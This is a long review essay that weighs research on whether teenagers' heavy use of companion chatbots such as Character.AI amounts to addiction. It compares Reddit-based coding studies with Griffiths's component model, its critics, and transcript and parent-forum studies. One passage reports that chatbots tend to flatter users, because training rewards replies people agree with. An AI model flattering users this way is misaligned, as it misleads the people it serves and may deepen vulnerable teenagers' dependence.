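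In one of the more unusual posts, a teenager who had deleted Character.AI described feeling that they had abandoned the characters. A teenager who deletes a game may miss it but is unlikely to feel guilty about hurting its feelings. In Drexel University's press release, Namvarpour said that leaving a chatbot can feel like "distancing from something meaningful" as well as giving up a habit.

The researchers offered this as an interpretation. They did not code any posts about games or social media, so they had no measured comparison. They still listed identifying emotional dynamics "unique" to teenagers' overreliance on AI companions as one of the paper's contributions. In the 2025 version, Namvarpour and colleagues also wrote that intense attachment and simulated intimacy made this overreliance distinct from earlier forms of digital overuse. The posts show that some teenagers felt such attachments,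 but a study of one app's users cannot establish that people who play games or use other platforms do not.

The study's counts suggest a good deal of overlap with heavy gaming. Three of the salience codes are mainly about a bond with a character: attachment (43), filling an emotional gap (25) and treating the character as a companion or real person (22). Together they account for 90 of the 394 times that the researchers applied an addiction code, or 23%. Many of the other codes could describe posts about almost any absorbing game, since players also neglect homework, hide how much they play, drop other hobbies and reinstall what they have deleted. The most common code, frustration with one's own use, is not specific to chatbots.

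Average time spent on Character.AI is also similar to that on other popular apps. The Decoder compared Anand's figure of 80 minutes a day with averages of 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. These figures cover users in general and measure only time, so teenagers might still find Character.AI harder to give up than TikTok.

Teenagers who play online with the same friends every night also have two-way conversation and a shared past, and their friends are real people. A chatbot, by contrast, is available at any hour and has no needs the user must consider. A friend in a game eventually goes to bed or gets tired of hearing about the same breakup, but a chatbot character keeps answering, which may comfort a teenager at two in the morning and also give them a reason to stay up.

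In their follow-up study, Namvarpour and colleagues explained in more detail why a chatbot might feel like a companion, identifying three qualities that work together. First, the chatbot answers what the user has just written, which they called contingent communication. Second, earlier conversations seem to carry over into later ones, giving the relationship a shared past. Third, a stable name, voice and personality can make it seem that someone is there. A character in a novel may have a rich personality but cannot answer the reader, while ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could answer but did not normally build up a long shared history.

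The researchers argued that these qualities together make the relationship feel mutual, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. They called this "perceived reciprocity" and proposed it as a way to study such relationships, but did not claim that it alone causes attachment or dependence. Their account distinguishes chatbots more clearly from books and early computer programs than from online games among friends.

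Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) also wrote, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, that problematic chatbot use "may differ" from addictions to older digital media. They pointed to chatbots' personalized, immediate replies and their tendency to flatter. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which replies are better, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. But Nagata and colleagues also thought chatbots could harm adolescents in many of the same ways that other digital media might. Their article is a review that cites the Drexel study as an example of problematic use, so it does not independently test that study's comparison.

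Researchers could test this directly by running the same search words on a forum for a popular game and another for a social media app, selecting posts by teenagers in the same way and applying the same 18 codes. They would need to reword a few codes, since a game may have no characters to talk to. If the study is right, attachment and grief should be more common among the Character.AI posts, while neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit might be about equally common in all three forums.

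## Whether the posts show addiction

The case for calling the teenagers' use an addiction rests mainly on those who tried to stop and failed. People who just enjoy an app don't usually resent it, delete it and soon reinstall it. Namvarpour said in Drexel University's press release that the patterns of conflict, withdrawal and relapse suggested more than frequent or enthusiastic use. One teenager quoted in the study described a cycle of "addiction, attempts to move on, having meltdowns", followed by vulnerability and relapse. Another wanted their "normal brain back" so they could handle their emotions without the bots.

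Many of the teenagers also called themselves addicted. This is some evidence of addiction, since a teenager knows better than anyone else whether an attempt to stop has worked. But the team had searched for "addict\*", so the word was bound to turn up, and people use it loosely. "I'm addicted to this app" can mean "I can't stop" or just "I love it". Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026) noted in *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* that the media and ordinary speakers sometimes overuse the word for eating sugar, looking at screens or exercising.

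The Drexel researchers chose an addiction model because, they wrote, it captures patterns common to many technologies and can help identify early signs of unhealthy engagement. A teenager can show these signs without having an addiction.

### All six components in one person

Griffiths wrote in his 2005 paper that all six components must be present before "a behaviour" counts as addictive. His examples, such as someone who feels no ill effects after stopping, make clear that he meant all six in one person, rather than spread across everyone who shares a habit. He also accepted that some people's behavior has "addictive elements" without being a full addiction. He repeated the passage in *The evolution of the ‘components model of addiction’* (2019) and wrote that the six components need empirical or clinical verification.

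The Drexel study gives the number of posts with each code but not the number that showed several components together. Mood modification was the rarest component, and the team applied its only code to 13 posts, so at most 13 of the 318 posts (4.1%) could show all six components. Combining posts by the same writer would raise this limit only slightly, to 4.5%, because those 13 posts came from at most 13 of the 291 accounts.

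The number of posts showing all six components of addiction is probably much lower than 13 and could be zero. The team applied 394 addiction codes to 318 posts, an average of about 1.2 per post, while a post with all six components would need at least six. If mood modification and relapse were unrelated, fewer than one post would be expected to contain both (13 × 15 ÷ 318 ≈ 0.6). They probably are related, since people often return to the app when they feel bad, and long posts also tend to collect more codes. But the number could come near 13 only if the two overlapped almost completely.

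Requiring only five of the six components would not raise the limit much. Each qualifying post would still need at least two of the three rarest components (mood modification, relapse and tolerance). The team applied codes for these three 46 times in all, so at most 23 posts (7.2%) could qualify.

Writers may have had symptoms that they didn't mention in their posts. Someone asking how to delete the app for good has little reason to add that half an hour of chatting used to be enough. If a psychologist had asked all 291 writers about each of the six components, more than 13 might have described all of them.

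The team listed the 39 posts about coping among the reasons for starting. Counting them would raise the total for mood modification to between 39 and 52. Relapse, with 15 posts, would then set the ceiling, which would rise only to 4.7%.

All these calculations use the team's codes unchanged, and some are looser than Griffiths's definitions. Critics of his model had objected that salience and tolerance need not be harmful. Griffiths replied in 2019 that his definitions were clearly negative, and blamed questionnaires that had dropped the negative wording. The most common salience code in the Drexel study, attachment to characters, also required only a strong emotional bond, not harm.

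### Withdrawal, grief or complaint

Withdrawal occurs when a person stops or suddenly cuts down, and it can be physical even when no drug is involved. Griffiths cited a 1992 study by Rosenthal and Lesieur in which at least 65% of pathological gamblers reported one or more physical effects, such as a racing heart or muscle aches. The gamblers reported more of these effects than a comparison group of people dependent on substances.

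The Drexel team applied withdrawal codes 33 times. Five of these were for thinking about the app after quitting, the only withdrawal code that required the teenager to have stopped chatting. Another 22 were for being upset by updates, and six were for trying similar sites. The team defined trying similar sites as a response to dissatisfaction, which could also describe a disappointed customer.

A teenager who is upset about an update might be in withdrawal, grieving for a character, or complaining about the product. Following the teenager for a few weeks could help tell these apart. Withdrawal should ease when the teenager starts chatting again, perhaps with any suitable character. Grief is for one character, so a replacement may not help much. A complaint should end when the company reverses the change or the teenager finds an app they like better.

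Some of the quoted posts look more like grief than withdrawal. The teenager who had lost several favorite characters could presumably still use the app and talk to others, just as a smoker whose usual brand disappears can avoid withdrawal by smoking another. Another teenager had tried similar apps but was still sad about leaving "the one I cared most bout", which could mean a character or Character.AI itself.

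Other posts are closer to withdrawal. One teenager felt anxious whenever they were offline, whether or not the app had changed. The teenager who cried because a favorite bot was down may also have been unable to chat at all, if the whole site had failed.

Namvarpour and colleagues classed these reactions as withdrawal in their results, but later wrote that teenagers had reacted to missing characters "with language of loss and grief". Vasiliu studied Replika users on a Reddit forum after the company removed erotic role-play from the app, and found that their grief, anger and distress resembled withdrawal. Many had described their chatbot relationships as a response to loneliness, trauma or unmet needs. They had therefore also lost a way of coping, which can distress people even if they aren't addicted.

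The maximum number of posts that could show all six components of addiction depends on what counts as withdrawal. If being upset by updates doesn't count, at most 11 posts show withdrawal and could therefore show all six. If only thoughts about the app after quitting count, the limit falls to five posts, or 1.6%. That is probably too strict, since some teenagers who were upset by updates may have had real withdrawal symptoms.

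Even distress after quitting might not show addiction. In *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future*, Van Rooij and Prause (2014) examined Griffiths's model and two other sets of criteria. They considered patients' reports of distress weak evidence of withdrawal, and wrote that nobody had demonstrated a matching biological change in gambling or internet use. However, their objection would also count against gambling disorder, which both diagnostic manuals accept without requiring a biological test.

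### Objections to calling it addiction

A few months before the first version of the Drexel study appeared, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argued against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They wrote that new technologies have often set off moral panics and that researchers have treated everyday habits as disorders before. They counted at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They wanted convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (being unable to manage important parts of life) before calling a behavior addictive. They found no robust evidence of this kind for ChatGPT or other conversational chatbots, and warned that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

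In the Drexel posts, teenagers described distress and failed attempts to stop using the chatbots, and some reported skipping classes or losing sleep. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found too little evidence of these kinds of harm. The posts provide some of the missing evidence, but they are unverified accounts by people who came forward because they were worried.

Their objection to borrowed criteria applies more fully. The Drexel team sorted signs of addiction under six headings from an existing model, and a complaint that fitted none of them would not have counted against the model. They could have tested the fit by recording how many of the teenagers' difficulties fell outside the six headings. If most did, another model might have described the posts better.

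Similar arguments about the internet are much older. Van Rooij and Prause reviewed the common criteria for internet addiction and found that many could also describe healthy people. Someone with an intense hobby may think about it constantly. People who go online to feel better may be coping well, and Van Rooij and Prause cited research on young women with cancer who used the internet for support.

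Harmful choices do not prove illness. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game psychologists use to study decisions, healthy players often prefer a deck that gives frequent small wins but loses money overall because of occasional large losses. A teenager who chats until 3 a.m. before an exam may likewise be making a bad decision without having a disorder.

Van Rooij and Prause also wanted stronger evidence of lost control than a person's own report. Researchers would need to show that the person could not stop even when they had another activity they valued. In the 18 Drexel posts about a new social life, the teenagers seem to have replaced chatting with something they valued more. But the study does not show how many others made friends and kept chatting as much as before.

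The addiction label could also do harm. Van Rooij and Prause acknowledged that a diagnosis can comfort people and help them make sense of a struggle. But they worried that treatment based on addiction might teach patients that they have no control, and so make them less confident that they can change. This could matter to the 15-year-old in the Drexel sample who already complained of poor self-control.

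They also argued that people do so many different things online that calling someone addicted to the internet is like saying someone with a drinking problem is addicted to a liquor store. This criticism is less relevant to the Drexel study, which looked at a single app whose users mostly do one thing.

### Chatbots as compensation for unmet needs

A teenager may spend every evening with a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Researchers call this compensatory use. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther proposed in 2014 that people may use the internet heavily more to make up for something missing in their lives than because the technology is addictive. If that is right, a lonely teenager who finds company should use the chatbot less, even without treatment for addiction.

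In *The adaptive ecological trap*, Gong and Li (2026) developed a version of this idea from interviews with 38 students aged 12 to 18 in central China. Teachers at two public secondary schools nominated students who showed signs of depending on generative AI, such as protesting when someone advised them to limit their use. The researchers then asked each student six yes-or-no questions and interviewed those who answered yes to at least four. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them instead of testing an existing theory.

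In their account, AI use begins as a reasonable response to a problem. One boy was bad at physics but feared being called stupid if he asked the teacher. A girl told AI her secrets because her parents might lecture her for overthinking. AI answers at once and doesn't scold, so students come to rely on it. Many then felt they were getting worse at thinking for themselves or dealing with other people, which left them with more problems and more reason to use AI.

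An eighth-grade girl said she often stayed up late chatting with AI, was too tired for class and did badly in her midterm exams. Her parents took away her phone, which led to fierce arguments. She felt more isolated at home, which made her want even more to tell the AI about her troubles.

This goes beyond simple compensation because it explains how a way of coping could make the original problem worse. It also looks rather like addiction. Gong and Li's screening questions asked about restlessness without AI, difficulty stopping and lying about use, which all resemble symptoms in the proposed criteria for gaming disorder. Gong and Li concluded that dependency was "not merely a behavioral addiction", but they had chosen students partly because they showed addiction-like signs.

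The researchers also interviewed no comparison group of students who had similar problems but used AI without difficulty, so the interviews can't show whether loneliness or trouble at school leads to dependency. They acknowledged that they relied on the students' own accounts for the sequence of events and that nobody had validated their six questions. They thought teachers might have noticed AI use for schoolwork more readily than private, emotional use. The study covered generative AI in general, so its results may not apply equally to companion chatbots.

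The Drexel posts fit compensatory use fairly well. Most of the reasons teenagers gave for starting concerned emotional support, one teenager kept returning to the app when feeling low, and some lost interest after finding company. Compensatory use is a less natural explanation for teenagers who began for fun and then found it hard to stop, unless the chats met a need they had not recognized.

Compensation and addiction might also occur together. In 2017 Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and others proposed that a behavior should not count as an addiction if it was a coping strategy or if an underlying disorder explained it better. Griffiths replied that this rule would exclude many people with alcoholism, because people often drink to cope with other problems. In his view, sustained harm, distress and impairment matter more than why the behavior began.

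Griffiths is right that having a reason to start using a chatbot does not rule out addiction. But the comparison with alcohol is imperfect, because alcohol acts on the body whatever the reason for drinking. If loneliness fully explains a teenager's chatbot use, and the use falls when they make friends, it is unclear what calling it an addiction would add.

### The risk of leaving problems undiagnosed

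Shen, Huang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and other institutions answered the critics more directly in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). They agreed that ordinary behavior should not be treated as an illness but argued that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms users. They presented their analysis of 334 Reddit entries as evidence that chatbot addiction exists. They also pointed out that researchers still disagree about the diagnosis of gaming disorder but accept that the cases involve serious harm and deserve study.

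Their concern is reasonable, since parents or clinicians may dismiss a problem that has no recognized name. But a school counselor can take a teenager's distress seriously, and help one who is losing sleep over a chatbot, without first deciding whether the problem is an addiction. The label matters more if it changes the treatment. A program for addiction might aim for complete abstinence, while a lonely teenager might benefit more from help making friends.

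Allache and colleagues described two ways to decide whether a new behavior is an addiction. Researchers can apply the criteria for substance addiction, which makes comparisons easier and lets them use established tests, or develop criteria from the behavior itself, which reduces the risk of diagnosing healthy people. The authors hoped to reconcile these approaches through craving, which they defined as an intense, persistent and involuntary desire. In an addiction, this desire takes priority over other rewards.

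Neither diagnostic manual currently lists craving as a criterion for a behavioral addiction. But Allache and colleagues cited studies that questioned people repeatedly in daily life and found that stronger cravings made gambling or pornography use more likely in the following hours. Researchers could similarly ask teenagers several times a day whether they felt an urge to chat and whether they wished they didn't. The Drexel team searched for "craving" but did not code it separately, and counted strong urges to return as obsessive use.

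Van Rooij and Prause had warned against circular reasoning in which researchers blame a problem on craving and then use the craving as proof that the problem exists. Researchers could partly avoid this circularity by measuring the urge before the behavior, but they would still need separate evidence that the chats were doing harm.

### Competing definitions and the requirements for a diagnosis

Researchers who study dependence on AI do not agree on what they are measuring. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" were often used interchangeably. One 2025 study called AI dependency a form of behavioral addiction, while another that year said dependence was generally less severe than addiction. Eight of the 37 studies gave no explicit definition.

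The questionnaires were just as varied. Researchers had adapted them from scales for social media, smartphones and computers, and one study used seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another questionnaire included the statement "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which someone might agree with only because they find ChatGPT useful. It also covered seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend, so a single score could combine convenience with emotional attachment.

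Dagnino and colleagues found eight studies of emotional dependence. Only three measured it mainly as an emotional bond, while the other five used addiction frameworks. The reviewers warned that researchers who borrow addiction criteria tend to assume that problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming, and can miss a preference for chatbots over people. The Drexel team partly avoided this problem by developing its detailed codes from the posts. It recorded attachment and the loss of relationships, but still had to place both under salience.

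Vasiliu identified at least seven questionnaires and found few studies that compared them, so a teenager could score highly on one and not on another. Vasiliu also warned of circular reasoning, because questions modeled on older addictions may seem to show a new addiction when they are measuring problematic internet use in general.

For Dagnino and colleagues, what makes use problematic is functional impairment, loss of control or distress, and neither frequent use nor attachment is enough. Vasiliu tentatively proposed looking for several of four features:

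- loss of control, such as failed attempts to cut down
- impairment at school, at work or in social life
- reliance on chatbots to manage emotions
- continued use despite knowing that it causes harm

These features fit the Drexel posts better than Griffiths's six components do because they don't require tolerance or withdrawal, which the teenagers seldom described. They also match two of the most common codes, frustration with excessive use and putting the app before everything else. If the accounts are accurate, "problematic use" is a reasonable description of many of them.

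A clinical diagnosis would require more information than most posts contain. A diagnosis of gaming disorder, for example, is based on serious impairment and symptoms over about a year. The Drexel study did not report how long each teenager had been using Character.AI or having trouble with it. A clinician would need to interview the teenager about when the problem began, how it affected daily life and what happened when they tried to stop. Parents or school records might help confirm the answers.

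The clinician would also have to consider other explanations. One teenager in the Drexel study used Character.AI "to deal with reality" and reported having ADHD and BPD (probably borderline personality disorder). Trouble with schoolwork could come from ADHD, the chatbot or both. Vasiliu noted that current methods often fail to show whether problematic internet use results from another disorder or is a problem in its own right.

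Vasiliu described one patient for whom a psychiatrist had more of this information, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression but no previous addictive tendencies. He had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With the psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and excluded romance from the conversations. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days without him having to give up the chatbot. This is only one case, and he was much older than the teenagers in the Drexel study.

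## Other studies of what companion users write

Adults also post online about chatbots they can't stop using, and much of what they describe resembles the teenagers' posts. Shen and colleagues, who presented at the same conference as the Drexel team, studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by users of all ages. These came from 14 communities, including some about AI or addiction and some for general advice.

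### Signs of addiction among users of all ages

Shen and colleagues used software to rank the posts in each community by how closely their meaning matched a query about chatbot addiction. They then screened the 100 best matches by hand and collected up to three popular comments under each post they kept. This method can find complaints that a keyword search would miss, but it still mostly finds people who think they have a problem.

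Three coders labeled the entries. On a sample of 85, they reached a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.69. They disagreed mainly over people who discussed chatbot addiction in general without saying they had experienced it. After the coders decided to exclude such entries, kappa rose to 0.78 on 78 new entries. They then divided the remaining 581 among themselves, so most entries presumably had only one coder. Even so, this is a better check than the Drexel team reported for its own coding of symptoms.

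Of the 334 entries, 197 described at least one symptom. Shen and colleagues reported each symptom as a share of those 197, while the Drexel percentages are shares of all 318 posts, whether or not they showed any sign of addiction. Because the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, the table adds a column that divides the British Columbia counts by all 334 entries. Some Drexel figures are ranges because one post could have several codes for the same component.

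| Component | Share of the 197 entries with symptoms | Share of all 334 entries | Share of the 318 Drexel posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55.3% | 32.6% | 14–45% |
| Conflict | 32.0% | 18.9% | 19–54% |
| Relapse | 22.8% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Withdrawal | 19.3% | 11.4% | 7–10% |
| Mood modification | 14.2% | 8.4% | 4% |
| Tolerance | not listed | not listed | 4–6% |

Some of the remaining differences come from definitions. Shen and colleagues defined relapse as an inability to cut down voluntarily, which could include someone who has never gone a day without the app. The Drexel team counted only quitting and returning as relapse, and classed frustration at failing to stop (60 posts) as conflict. This difference alone could explain why relapse looks almost three times as common in the British Columbia data.

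Tolerance is missing because Shen and colleagues did not find it in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Some users mentioned spending longer with chatbots, but more often they described using them in more ways, by opening several conversations at once or bringing them new kinds of problems. The researchers suggested that this broadening might be a form of tolerance, and cited earlier research in which gamers described wanting new rewards rather than more hours. But people also find new uses for a tool because it is useful, so the broadening would count as tolerance only if the old uses had stopped satisfying them.

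The coders also recorded problems outside Griffiths's model. Difficulty managing emotions appeared in 47 entries, slightly more than relapse. Another 24 described changes in thinking, such as brain fog or worse writing, and six described changes in personality. Two described dreaming about using a chatbot while trying to quit, and one of the two woke up believing they had broken their streak of days without AI. Together these problems made up about a fifth of all the symptoms recorded.

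One user reported five of the six components in a single entry. They opened the chatbots whenever they tried to return to an old hobby, reinstalled the app whenever they deleted it, and looked forward to nothing else. Their chest hurt when they did anything other than chat, and only chatting relieved the stress. If this account is accurate, the user comes close to meeting Griffiths's standard for a single person, which the Drexel study could not test with its counts.

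Such cases were probably uncommon. Mood modification appeared in 28 entries, so at most 28 could contain all five components, and the average entry with symptoms contained only 1.4 of them. Salience appeared in more of the common combinations than any other symptom, and Shen and colleagues thought that preoccupation with chatbots might help cause the rest. But salience was the most common symptom, so it would appear in many combinations even if the symptoms were unrelated. The entries also can't establish which symptom came first.

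### Role-play, companionship and endless questions

Shen and colleagues sorted 224 of the entries into three types of addiction. The largest, with 125 entries, was "escapist roleplay", in which users became absorbed in fictional worlds they had made with the chatbot. One user had enjoyed exploring their own worlds as their own character, and eventually had little interest in anything else. The second, "pseudosocial companion" (86 entries), covered people who had become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner. The third, "epistemic rabbit hole" (13 entries), covered people who could not stop asking questions. One decided they had to stop after noticing a bad headache and brain fog, but the urge to look things up made stopping hard. This user thought AI search had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube had.

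Loneliness was much more common among the companion users. Of the 40 companion entries that mentioned relevant personal circumstances, 23 mentioned loneliness, compared with eight of 45 in the role-play group. In the role-play group, 22 mentioned maladaptive daydreaming (fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life). The idea that people use chatbots to make up for missing company therefore fits companion users better than role-play users, some of whom might spend every evening on a story even if they have plenty of friends.

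These two types overlap, since someone can fall in love with a character in the middle of a long adventure. The coders assigned each such entry to the type that seemed to dominate. They found sexual content in 23 posts but did not make it a fourth type, because it could accompany any of the others. The 13 entries about endless questioning are too few to establish a distinct type, and they have little to do with companionship.

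To explain all three, Shen and colleagues proposed the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with very little effort. One user was always thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started. This describes the appeal of chatbots well, but casual users can get what they want just as easily, so something else must explain why some people lose control and others don't.

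### Advice on quitting

In 79 of the entries, users said whether a method they had tried helped them stop. The most common method was to break the habit, usually by deleting the app or account. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 did not.

Role-players reported better results with substitutes. Users described hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with people, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. One user recommended choosing a hobby that matched the characters, such as trying new recipes if the stories were about chefs. Making real connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players.

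If the type of use made no difference, a split that clean among seven people would happen by chance about once in 35 times. But the researchers looked for patterns across many themes, so a few striking ones would probably appear by luck. People who have quit may also credit whatever they were doing at the time for their success. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it agrees with the 18 Drexel posts in which teenagers needed the chatbot less once they had more company.

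Teenagers who ask for help on Reddit may not get this kind of advice. Most of the replies that Namvarpour and colleagues studied in *You Need to Drop the App* offered information or emotional support, but the British Columbia users found dropping the app, as the title advises, helpful only about half the time.

In *Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?*, the same team (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) reported that commenters on r/CharacterAI who discussed responsibility often assigned it to parents and companies rather than to teenagers. They saw parents as gatekeepers and criticized how the company designed and ran its product, but disagreed over whether restrictions would take too much freedom from teenagers.

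The teenagers were harder on themselves than the commenters were. In the original sample, the most common sign of addiction was frustration with their own use, and 18 posts expressed shame. Commenters who blame the product might relieve some of that shame, but their opinions are weak evidence of who is responsible, because many of them presumably use Character.AI and have their own complaints about the company.

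### Benefits and harms in a larger sample

In September 2026 the Drexel group released a preprint, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, based on a much larger collection of posts. Namvarpour and colleagues began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them to 9,884 with a keyword search. This time the keywords included loneliness, lost sleep and trouble at school as well as addiction. The researchers again used the language model GPT-4o mini, and classified 6,511 of the posts as written by teenagers. Removing duplicates, deleted texts and very short posts left 5,608.

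The model then copied out passages about dependence, attachment, coping and related problems. Language models sometimes invent or alter quotations, so the team kept a passage only if it appeared word for word in the original post. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. Software grouped similar quotations. Two of the researchers then reviewed the groups, kept 53 topics and arranged them into seven themes.

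| Theme | Posts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, social and academic costs of dependence | 1,730 | 3,068 |
| AI as an emotional support that is always available | 1,553 | 2,561 |
| Emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and well-being | 844 | 1,154 |
| Characters that fall into gendered or sexual roles | 801 | 1,083 |
| Effects of role-play on identity, memory and emotions | 664 | 929 |
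| Dependence on a company's updates, subscriptions and data practices | 584 | 816 |
| Adolescents' vulnerability and safeguards for minors | 401 | 667 |

A post can belong to several themes, so the counts add up to more than 3,930. The counts are also easy to misread because the largest theme covers using AI for schoolwork, getting around software that detects AI writing, and fear of being caught. It might include both a student who had ChatGPT write an essay and one who chatted with a character instead of studying for an exam.

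The counts also can't show whether harm was more common than benefit, because the instructions for choosing quotations prioritized dependence, distress, loneliness and problems at school, and did not mention enjoyment, creativity or practice for real conversations. Some users still described benefits. One practiced romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to tell a crush. Another tried out different pronouns, found this less awkward than with a person, and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. A third found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly.

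Other users described harm from the same kinds of conversation. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it was not real. Another thought their personality was becoming more like the character they played, and a third sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat. Grades alone would not have revealed the problems of one user, who had done well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it and had kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

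The companies' control over the chatbots added to some users' difficulties. One user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack, and another kept paying for a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Some copied old conversations into new accounts to continue with the same characters. Teenagers also disagreed with broad age limits that removed support along with sexual content.

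Namvarpour and colleagues tested their age classifier on 1,000 posts. They reported a precision of 0.954 (the share of posts it accepted that were judged to be by teenagers) and a recall of 0.740 (the share of posts judged to be by teenagers that it found). Together with the reported accuracy of 0.908, these figures imply that human raters judged about 311 of the posts to be by teenagers. The classifier found about 230 of these, missed 81, and wrongly accepted 11 others, so most of its errors were missed posts, which the researchers would prefer to wrongly accepted ones.

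The model accepted about 24% of posts in the test but 66% of the 9,884 candidates in the full collection. If its error rates had stayed the same, teenagers would have had to write almost nine in ten of the candidates. That seems too many for a search that covered general forums such as r/ChatGPT, so the model probably accepted a larger share of adults' posts than it did in the test. The researchers called the posts "teen relevant" because they had not verified anyone's age. Some posts may not have been about chatbots, since 32 came from r/geminis, a name that suggests the star sign more than Google's Gemini.

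### Teenagers and parents on general forums

For *What Parents Can See*, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and other institutions used two general forums for teenagers and six for parents, rather than forums about chatbots, which attract people with strong feelings about them. They selected 1,489 posts by teenagers and 139 by parents about young people's use of AI companions, all made between January 2023 and mid-July 2026. They counted ChatGPT and similar assistants as companions when people used them for company or emotional support. After two people had tested a set of 20 codes on a separate sample, a language model applied the codes to the posts.

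Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, in 19% of their posts. More of their posts, 27%, described emotional support as a benefit. Overall, 40% of the posts described a benefit and 31% described a risk. In the more severe accounts of dependence, one teenager described a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleep or food, and another relied on a chatbot to hold back suicidal thoughts and was frightened when it went down.

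These percentages come closer than Drexel's to measuring how often teenagers bring up dependence when they write about companions, because the researchers did not search for words such as "addicted" or "quit". They are still percentages of posts rather than of teenagers. A passing joke about Character.AI being down counted as a relevant post, which lowers the percentage for every risk and benefit. The coding of emotional support as a benefit was also fairly unreliable, with a kappa of 0.57 between the model and the human coders, compared with 0.84 for attachment and dependence.

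Parents mentioned attachment and dependence about as often as teenagers did, in 16% of their posts. The three-point difference could easily be chance, since only 139 posts came from parents. The two groups differed far more over sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content, which came up in 47% of parents' posts and 6% of teenagers', and over emotional support, which only 5% of parents mentioned as a benefit.

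The researchers attributed these gaps to what parents can see. A parent may notice a child is awake at 2 a.m., and explicit messages stand out in a chat log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other, so the parent may never learn that the chatbot was providing comfort. Parents mostly described restricting use (39%) or monitoring it (37%), and only four of the 139 posts described a parent joining in.

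This explanation is plausible, but some of the differences could come from the forums themselves. Parents often post after discovering something alarming, and rarely because a child feels better after a chat. The parents were also writing about children of any age, and the benefits they mentioned mostly concerned young or neurodivergent children, so they may not have been describing anyone like the teenagers in the other group.

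### Overreliance in the conversations themselves

All but one of these studies rely on what people say about their chatbot use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined the chats instead. It analyzed 114 transcripts that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, none of them teenagers, had donated to an earlier study.

The researchers listed 14 behaviors that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings were justified. They separately listed 35 kinds of harm, including distress, loss of confidence and damage to other relationships. Three to five people coded each transcript and kept a label when a majority agreed. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

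The first figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread sign, found in 58 of the 72 transcripts, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when one person asked a character to talk about its life as a spy. The most frequent sign overall was sharing details of one's private life. Both are a normal part of using a companion app, and the researchers said that no single behavior proved dependence. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages that showed any sign.

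Behaviors closer to addiction were rare, with only one instance of compulsive return and five of people saying they had no need to talk to anyone else. This is only weak evidence that such behavior is uncommon, because people have little reason to tell a chatbot that they have just reinstalled it. The coders agreed less about compulsive return than about any other behavior for which the researchers could calculate agreement. When the team tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviors automatically, the models did reasonably well on 12 but never detected the two described here.

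The link between overreliance and harm comes partly from how the two were defined. Nguyen and colleagues counted emotional dependence on the AI as a sign of overreliance and "dependency" as a harm, so the same message could show both. Other harms were more distinct from overreliance. A man who had just told his chatbot that his wife was cheating on him became more upset when it replied by asking his name. A woman felt sad to be confiding in an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. Her sadness may have come from her loneliness, which the chatbot perhaps only made her notice.

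The team also excluded 41 transcripts that contained only storytelling, because a line written for a character may not express what the user feels. This was sensible, but it left out the kind of use that Shen and colleagues found most often among people who called themselves addicted. Someone who spends six hours a night on an adventure story might never write anything to the chatbot that counts as emotional overreliance.

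### How far the studies support one another

The Drexel papers provide little independent confirmation of one another. The original study used only posts from r/CharacterAI, the July papers examined replies to the same kind of post, and the September preprint drew 2,254 of its 3,930 posts (57%) from that forum. Some posts may appear in more than one dataset. One user in the preprint described a chatbot that served as therapist, friend, partner and listener without asking for anything in return, which closely matches an account in the original study's 318 posts. The same lab chose the search terms and used the same language model to guess ages.

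The British Columbia study is more independent because different researchers used a different search and included adults. Its results make it unlikely that the Drexel team's main findings came only from how the team coded the posts. People on other forums also reported failed attempts to quit, neglected responsibilities and distress. But many of the users Shen and colleagues quoted were also on Character.AI, and both teams looked for people who wrote about addiction and sorted most of the problems those people described under Griffiths's headings. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that such experiences recur, but much weaker evidence that Griffiths's model is the right way to describe them.

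Collecting more posts of this kind would not show how common the problem is. Similarly, interviewing 4,000 people in doctors' waiting rooms instead of 300 would give a fuller list of illnesses, but not the share of the population that is ill.

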